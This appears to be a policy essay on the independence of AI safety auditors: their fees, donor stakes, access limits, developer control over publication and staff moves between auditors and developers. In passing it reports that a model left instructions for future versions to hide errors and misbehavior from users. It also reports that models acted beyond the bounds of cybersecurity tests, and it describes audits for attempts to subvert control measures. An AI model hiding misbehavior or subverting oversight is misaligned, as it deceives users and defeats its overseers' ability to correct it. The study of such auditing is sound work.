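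Being paid by the developer should push AI auditors toward leniency too. If the pattern also carries over, the leniency would appear when a model is close to a safety limit and the developer is an important client, and easy cases would not reveal it. The size of the effect does not carry over. Investors can compare a bond's rating with another agency's and with later defaults, while AI audits are harder to check, which could make leniency worse. But many AI auditors took up the work because they worry about AI, and rating analysts had no comparable reason to resist a client. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, also changed who paid, but it changed several other rules at once, so the bond study is a cleaner test of payment alone.

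### When the auditor has other business with the developer

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to large businesses, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use them. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose sales.

Accountants had a similar argument about consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Critics suspected that auditors were lenient about companies' accounts to protect their consulting income. From early 2001 the SEC made companies publish what they paid their auditors for each kind of service, and researchers began to test whether the critics were right.

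The first prominent result supported the critics. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported in 2002 that companies that bought relatively more non-audit work from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and that they made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to improve their results. In 2003, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed that the finding depended on how researchers measured those adjustments. They found little support for it after allowing for differences in company performance.

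Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied a more serious decision, whether to warn that a company may not survive as a going concern. They found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to issue these warnings. In 2004, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz examined whether companies that bought more services from their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often. They found no consistent link for fees for designing financial information systems or for internal audit work. Companies that bought more of a miscellaneous group of other services did correct their accounts more often, but those that bought tax advice corrected them less often. By then, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

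These results are a good reason not to assume that every extra contract corrupts an auditor. They fit with Reynolds and Francis's finding about big clients, but both are averages, which can hide a few bad cases. The auditors also faced lawsuits and a regulator, and they were selling services to the client. Accenture helps sell Claude to others, so it would have a reason to want Claude to look safe even if Anthropic never paid it. The accounting studies did not measure that kind of tie.

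### Free tokens

METR accepts none of these fees, but it does accept free tokens, which are a payment in kind. It calls them "significant" without giving a dollar value. Running a model usually costs a developer less than it charges customers, so free tokens save the auditor more than they cost the developer. They also do not show up as a donation.

Some free use of a model is hardly a gift, because METR cannot test a model without running it. OpenAI is supplying Apollo and Transluce with the computing power for their current assessments of its systems, according to thezvi, and it would be odd to make them pay for it. But METR also uses its free tokens for general research and engineering. Free tokens for this work lower METR's running costs, and it would have to find the money elsewhere if developers stopped providing them.

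According to KPBS, METR disclosed in one of its reports that free computing power and its work with nonpublic models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free computing power is easier to replace, because METR could buy tokens for a released model but can't buy access to an unreleased one without the developer's permission.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* also allows such credits, but commits Transluce to disclosing them in each piece of research that uses them. This is more useful to readers than a general statement on a website. Disclosing the credits' value as well would let readers compare them with the auditor's other income.

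### Donors, and where their money comes from

METR can afford to turn down fees because its donors now give much more. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project in which METR and the research organisation RAND were to develop tests for dangerous AI abilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to its tax filing. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported.

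Doubling the $71 million would not give METR's annual income, because a commitment may cover several years. The sum is still large for such a small organisation. If METR had 50 employees, each costing $500,000 a year including overheads, the commitments would pay for the whole staff for almost three years. No single displeased developer could put METR out of business.

Some of the people who can afford to fund AI auditors became rich, or much richer, by investing in AI companies. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR bans gifts from developers' employees, but the ban does not cover investors who have never worked for a developer.

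Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes what share of its revenue they make up. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce may take paid evaluation work in future but says it has done none so far.

Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, after receiving 32% of one year's revenue from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Those donors might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, but would probably be much less happy with one on Anthropic, since a fall in Anthropic's value could leave them with less to give. Transluce's figure also counts only people who worked at Anthropic when they donated, so it would exclude someone who had left a month earlier with a fortune in Anthropic shares.

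The donors who have attracted the most attention are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Forbes estimates summarised in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, they moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes first valued the stake at $500 million and later judged that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

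In autumn 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, claimed that this stake helps to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos did not verify the claim. METR's list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from many people. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

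The connection is easier to document for Epoch. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, $8.5 million in April 2025, and smaller grants for particular projects. Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner. So a philanthropic network with money in Anthropic supports an organisation that publishes measurements of Anthropic's models, regardless of how the shares themselves were transferred.

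Moskovitz's reply addresses personal profit but not the foundation's own interest. If a critical report took 1% off Anthropic's value, a foundation with 0.8% of the company would lose about $77 million, more than METR raised in its record six months. The foundation would have less to give to causes it cares about. This incentive would affect an audit only if the auditor received money from that foundation, knew about the stake and expected the foundation's staff to punish it for an honest report. The staff may not do that, because funders who support AI safety work out of fear of a catastrophe would be acting against their own purpose.

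The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks this defence misses the point. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations whose chair works at Transluce. He traced its members' funding and staff and described a pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund the evaluators, while people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

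Bak-Coleman's argument is about the appearance of independence more than bias in any particular report. He applies to the whole network much the same reasonable-outsider test that METR's own policy uses for staff conflicts of interest. He expects defenders to answer that donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds. He replies that individual intentions do not settle whether the public can trust the structure.

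Some people involved with the forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, the forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. He was not persuaded, and in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) he objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR responds to such doubts by saying that independent funding lets it choose its own research and helps keep that research accurate. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict that it cannot remove.

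Bak-Coleman's comparisons are stronger for some auditors than for others. One is with drug research, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often than other studies. Those sponsors made the products being tested, so the closest AI parallel is a developer paying its own evaluator, as Anthropic pays Accenture. A donor who invested in Anthropic and then gave to a fund that supports METR is several steps further removed, and nobody has measured how much influence such indirect funding has.

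Outsiders cannot apply METR's test without knowing the funding details. METR names its supporters but not how much each gives, so readers cannot tell whether one dominates. Transluce gives percentages, but only for funding from developers and their employees. Epoch is the most informative of the three because it lists every gift of $70,000 or more with its date and often its purpose. None of the three discloses which donors own shares in which AI companies.

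### Investors and Goodfire

For-profit evaluators often raise money from venture capital funds, which expect fast growth. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. LMArena is not a safety auditor, since its main product ranks models by which answers users prefer, but it shows how large a venture-funded evaluator can become. It raised $150 million in January at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026).

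LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and its annualised sales had passed $30 million by December 2025. Its investors were paying more than 50 times annual sales. That price makes sense only if they expect sales to grow enormously, and AI developers are among the most obvious buyers. One of the investors, Lightspeed Venture Partners, also led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in 2025. An evaluator in this position has to keep its customers happy, and its owners may also hold shares in one of them.

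In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, accused LMArena of favouring a few large developers by letting them test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. LMArena disputed the analysis and said that its rules were open to every developer. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with those developers. The private testing took place before LMArena launched its first paid product in September 2025, so LMArena's fees cannot explain the testing.

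Goodfire has the most complicated ties to AI developers of any current AI auditor. Anthropic became a part-owner in April 2025, when it invested as part of a $50 million round, and in November 2026 its main competitor, OpenAI, appointed Goodfire as one of its four assessors. OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, but Goodfire turned it down.

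Anthropic's investment could influence Goodfire in either direction. Anthropic might benefit as a rival if Goodfire found something embarrassing at OpenAI, but it also benefits as a shareholder when Goodfire's customers are satisfied. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, though taking part in one investment round does not normally give an investor control.

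OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire may matter more. Goodfire's founders and staff presumably own shares in it, and OpenAI, which was once ready to pay billions for those shares, could make another offer, so they would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI. Their refusal to sell counts in their favour, since people who cared only about money would probably have sold, but they might still accept a higher offer.

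OpenAI presents Goodfire as one of its independent assessors, so all of this matters more than it would if Goodfire only supplied OpenAI's researchers, who have every reason to want accurate findings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its promise of independent assessment under the White House accord. Work that OpenAI counts towards a public promise should meet a higher standard than ordinary contract work, including a clear statement of who owns the assessor.

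### Government money

Governments also fund some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute supports METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Neither body sells AI models or owns shares in a developer.

Governments that fund evaluators still have interests of their own. The British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 about using their systems in public services, so it is a potential customer of both companies as well as a funder of evaluators. A minister who has promised that AI will bring investment may not welcome a report that deters investors. Under its European contract, METR advises the AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models under the European Union's AI Act, while relying on invitations from the companies that the office regulates. A developer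 might hesitate to show METR something it doesn't want the AI Office to see.

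## Dependence on the developer for access and renewal

An auditor that takes no money from a developer can still lose by displeasing it. METR, for example, could lose access to unreleased models, training records and engineers. The value of an engagement (*V* in the condition for when an auditor gains by softening its findings) therefore need not be money.

Losing one developer's cooperation could damage an auditor's other work too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If one of the four refused to take part next time, the new report would cover less of the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* that evaluators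 know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### From scope to renewal

A developer can influence an audit before it begins by limiting its scope. An auditor that agrees to study one model for one month may write an honest report but miss a serious problem in another model. Readers who remember only that outsiders examined the company may overestimate how much they examined. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the auditor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer could use such a power to exclude someone about to join a competitor, or someone known for harsh reports.

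Government testers also depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that those safeguards blocked every verified serious attempt to misuse the model for hacking. Although the institute had ample expertise and no fee at stake, the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

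After the parties agree on the scope, the developer decides what evidence to hand over. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an API, which let it send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and sent updated answers to a METR questionnaire. METR could run its own tests on the model but had no comparable way to check the questionnaire answers.

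During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, according to Reuters. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit and filling the gaps, but auditors can request missing data only if they have reason to think it exists, as these researchers did.

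Auditors cannot reach some conclusions without records that developers dislike sharing. If a model passes a test of whether it will let people switch it off, it may be safe, or the developer may have trained it to pass that kind of test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has argued that telling the two apart requires access to material such as training data.

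Interviews with employees can reveal information that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, in a report that Boise State Public Radio republished. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI similarly says that it invites outside assessments because they protect the company against blind spots. If the developer chooses the interviewees, however, it can choose people who will give the official account, and even a frank employee will be aware that the employer knows who spoke to the auditor.

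The developer usually sees a draft before the public does, which is useful because it can correct mistakes and spot confidential details. But METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Lawyers may need to check a text for trade secrets. Communications staff look after the company's image, so it is harder to see why an auditor should need their approval.

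After reading OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. Changes of emphasis and tone can still matter, because a reader with ten minutes will mostly remember the findings that come first and sound serious.

Readers can judge redactions more easily if the auditor is allowed to say what effect they had. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers learn a good deal from this statement, and it reveals no confidential information.

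METR and Redwood had weaker terms when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, although they expect more transparency in future. If the summary doesn't mention a weakness, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers found none or OpenAI removed it.

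Control over publication was still in dispute this autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September, but two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that both were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

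Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish confidential information. The developer's control over the report depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes everything the auditor learns on site, the auditor in effect needs the developer's approval to publish the report.

Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. This precaution is understandable, but it means that a new auditor has to write reports that Anthropic will approve before it can publish without approval, while it has little reputation of its own to protect.

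Finally, developers can influence auditors by deciding whether to invite them back. METR and Redwood disclosed that a wish not to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. This is the most direct evidence that dependence on access affects what AI auditors write. It does not show that METR and Redwood softened any particular finding, and they volunteered the information.

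An auditor who cares only about public safety may reasonably think that a slightly gentler report is justified if it helps persuade developers to keep giving outsiders access. Each decision can be sensible on its own, but a long series of such reports would give readers too favourable a picture. Refusing fees doesn't reduce this incentive, because it comes from the auditor's commitment to public safety.

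Auditors also have some power over developers. OpenAI has publicly named its assessors and cites their work in support of its promises under the White House accord. If METR quit and explained why, OpenAI would be embarrassed, and few other organisations could replace METR. But METR could make that threat only if its contract allowed it to explain, and quitting would end the access it wanted to improve.

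### The agreements of 16 November

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports that OpenAI will pay Apollo Research and Goodfire under its agreements with them. It will not pay METR or Transluce under theirs, although both may accept computing credits.

| Auditor | What it will examine | Fee from OpenAI | Main limits |
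|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to get around the measures that keep them under control | Yes | Four months; agreed models and periods; approved staff only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Yes | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No | One training run in the first phase |
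| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No | Six weeks; approved staff only; no public results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for what Apollo calls subversion, a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and control measures or those of later models. This worry has some basis, since OpenAI recently published evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and misbehavior from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

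Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Its researchers will see relevant code, training data, and records of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. They can also question versions of a model saved partway through training. This is much more access than METR had for its June evaluation.

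Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold information or redact Apollo's reports merely because the content is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. However, OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which would make the conclusion difficult for anyone else to check.

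Apollo's researchers may talk only to authorised employees chosen by OpenAI, although Apollo can suggest names. If another employee brings up relevant confidential information, Apollo has to stop the exchange and go through OpenAI. An employee who is not authorised therefore cannot tell Apollo about a problem in confidence.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement that thezvi quotes. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the fact. If the logs fall outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

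It is reasonable to want more than one person's word, since the engineer could be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But an auditor could address that concern by looking for a second witness or describing the statement as unconfirmed. OpenAI's rule gives the decision to OpenAI, which the statement might embarrass. The main protection is Apollo's right to disclose a refusal. It works best if refusals are rare, because readers would stop noticing them if OpenAI declined many attestations for ordinary reasons.

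METR's assessment has a narrower subject, but METR has more freedom in how it investigates. It will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will decide for itself what to search for and which experiments to run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

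Transluce has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models and how test results influence decisions to release them. The influence on release decisions is the more important subject for the public, since a good test is little use if the company ignores the result. The follow-up would give Transluce its best access, but the two sides have only said they intend it, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI during the first six weeks.

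One part of the programme reduces management's control. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will have access to full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. It can therefore read any important passage that managers cut from the public version, and ask the assessors whether they got what they needed. However, the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the arrangement does not require it to tell the public what it learns.

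### The pledge of employee-like access

Critics say OpenAI's assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Von Arx pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi added that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had made that check the first duty of Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

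Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before the announcement, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Both men know the company from inside but are also in a dispute with it. Mother Jones makes much the same case against the agreements, and discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

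OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Apollo, which wanted broader rights, calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

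The pledge was vague, and few employees of a large company can see everything, so an auditor could have employee-like access without seeing every file. But employees can talk to their colleagues without the company approving each one, and they can read their own team's messages. The agreements clearly fall short of the pledge on these two points. The access to training records is much closer to what a researcher at OpenAI would have.

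The lack of standards does not fully explain the gap, because Anthropic also lacked them a month earlier, when it let six METR employees talk to its staff much as colleagues would. But Anthropic gave these terms to only one auditor, which it already knew well, while OpenAI started with four at once. The White House accord does not oblige OpenAI to widen the range of people and subjects in its follow-up agreements, but if OpenAI does so, the first round will look like caution.

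### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October OpenAI said that it had parted ways with three people who had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the first reports did not identify the information or the outside group involved, or connect the dismissals to that investigation.

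Korbak and Balesni, however, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, the three researchers denied mishandling information outside established procedures. According to the letter, the company was writing its internal policies during the investigation, and Korbak thought he was complying with them when he talked to evaluators to build trust. Balesni had been working on whether people can still monitor the reasoning of advanced models. The letter said he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

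In an account that does not concern evaluators, Wang wrote that OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and IT had not removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. It said its investigation had found clear policy violations and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot check the details that might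 settle the dispute.

An auditor could lose sources whichever side is right about why the employees were dismissed. An employee who knows about a flaw in a safety test might wonder whether to mention it to an evaluator. She knows that three colleagues lost their jobs and that at least two of them blame their contact with evaluators, but she doesn't know exactly what they did. If OpenAI dismissed them for serious misconduct, she may be safe, but she can't be sure, so she may say less than the rules allow. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

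The auditor would have trouble noticing that staff were volunteering less, because they would still give interviews and answer questions. The auditor might then find fewer problems and give the company a better result because its staff had become more cautious.

Clear rules could limit the damage. An employee on Apollo's approved list at least knows that she may talk to Apollo, whereas Korbak could not have been sure of this if the policies were changing as he worked. The list protects her in this respect, but it also confirms to employees who are not on it that talking to the auditor about confidential matters is risky.

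### Reasons for the limits

A training method that took a developer a year to work out may be worth a great deal to a competitor, and an evaluator could pass it on unintentionally, just by knowing which approaches had failed. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo hopes to carry out full embedded evaluations at several developers. Evaluators can also change jobs. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

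Auditors can also be a security risk. In August METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several developers is an obvious target. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two of its outside testing partners. Some such tests deliberately use weakened safeguards.

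These risks justify some limits better than others. Requiring auditors to work on company devices reduces the chance of theft, and the auditors lose little except convenience. Security is a much weaker reason for a developer to choose whom auditors interview or to have its communications staff approve their report. A developer could let auditors speak to anyone on site and still stop them from taking documents home.

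Some protective measures would also make auditors less independent. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. This might prevent leaks, but few employees would criticise their managers to an evaluator with an observer in the room. Another idea was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to whole organisations, each auditor would depend on a single frontier developer and would have no other developers' business to lose if it softened its findings. A ban that applied only to individual evaluators would do less harm. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to this, since the six people inside the company work separately from their METR colleagues.

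The hardest cases are those where the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence about safety. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, some newer model designs make it harder for people to follow a model's chain of thought, which weakens one of the main ways of catching bad behavior. A competitor would like to know about such a design, and an auditor who doesn't know about it might misjudge the monitoring.

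OpenAI has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, but a document about such a design would also be commercially valuable, so OpenAI could withhold it for that reason and still keep its promise. Somebody outside the project would have to see the document to judge whether withholding it was justified. The Safety and Security Committee could see it if it asked, but Apollo could only report that it had been unable to assess the question.

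## Job offers, past employment and shares

An auditing organisation can refuse a developer's money while its employees hope to work for that developer. The condition under which an auditor gains by softening a finding also applies to individual employees, with a career as *V*. An evaluator may hope for a job at the developer, negotiate one during the audit, have left the developer recently, or still own its shares. One person can be in several of these positions at once, since people who leave a developer often keep some shares. But each position gives the evaluator something different to lose, and outsiders can discover some of them far more easily than others.

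### A small labour market

Developers and auditors recruit from the same small group of people. METR grew out of a research centre founded by a former OpenAI team leader, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

People also move from auditors to AI companies. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after her staff helped test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had come from auditors. Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research when they published a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models.

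Bak-Coleman traced such career moves across the evaluators' forum he criticises. One of his examples is the chief executive of Guidelight, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

None of these moves is evidence of a biased report. Someone who has never worked on a frontier model may not know where to look for problems, and only a handful of companies can provide that experience. But an evaluator in this market knows that she may later work for the company she is evaluating.

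The pay gap between outside evaluators and developers' staff depends on whether one counts shares. METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to give its staff. At the developers, shares can be worth far more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A few very large awards may have raised that average, so a typical evaluator might receive less. Government testers are paid less than METR's staff. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised many technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. An evaluator who moves from METR to a developer may therefore earn a similar salary but also receive valuable shares, while one who leaves a government institute would probably get both a higher salary and shares.

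### Hoping for a job

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs at evaluated companies among the threats to independence, and compare taking such jobs to regulators joining firms they once oversaw. They add that research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Research on these moves, which economists call the revolving door, has produced more mixed results.

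Economists have two rival explanations of how the hope of a job affects an overseer. In one, she is lenient so that a future employer will reward her with a job. In the other, she is tough to show her skill, because an employer that has seen her find hidden problems will want to hire her to find them for it, or to defend it against other overseers.

The best evidence for leniency comes from credit ratings. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. As in the study of S&P's fees, they compared the ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company, and they looked at how the gap changed before the analyst switched jobs.

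The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving. Cornaggia and colleagues found no such inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. The analysts' ratings of their future employers also became less informative when compared with market measures of credit quality, which suggests they had not learned something good about the company that others had missed. The study covers only analysts who got the job, so it cannot show how many others were lenient and never received an offer, or how many hoped for one and stayed strict.

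For *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal studied the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had got tougher results, on average, than those who didn't, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been lenient to win jobs there. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses, more often led to criminal proceedings, and more often named the chief executive as a defendant. Some smaller groups of lawyers did show signs of leniency.

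Law firms may hire the best lawyers, who would have won more whether or not they hoped for such a job. The sample also includes only cases that the SEC decided to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who helped a company by arguing that the SEC should not sue. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who agrees to leave an awkward subject out of an evaluation's scope.

Bank supervision offers less direct evidence. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of public CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, one would expect more regulators to leave for banks after periods of little enforcement. Lucca and colleagues found that more people both left and entered regulation when enforcement was intense. They thought this fitted a different explanation, in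 which regulators benefit from complicated rules because banks then need people who understand them. But their data show when people changed jobs, not how each regulator treated a future employer, so they don't rule out individual favours.

They also found that more regulators left for the private sector during booms, and that regulators, especially the better educated, were staying in their jobs for shorter periods. AI audit organizations are recruiting during a boom, so even if nobody softens a finding, they may struggle to keep people long enough for them to become good at the work.

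AI auditing looks like credit rating in the most important respect, which is who hires the people who leave. Credit analysts went to work for companies they had rated. SEC lawyers mostly joined law firms, which earn money from clients who fear the SEC and so have reason to value someone who knows how to win an SEC case. AI evaluators have few employers of that kind. Consultancies may one day hire them to prepare developers for audits, but for now their obvious next employer is a developer.

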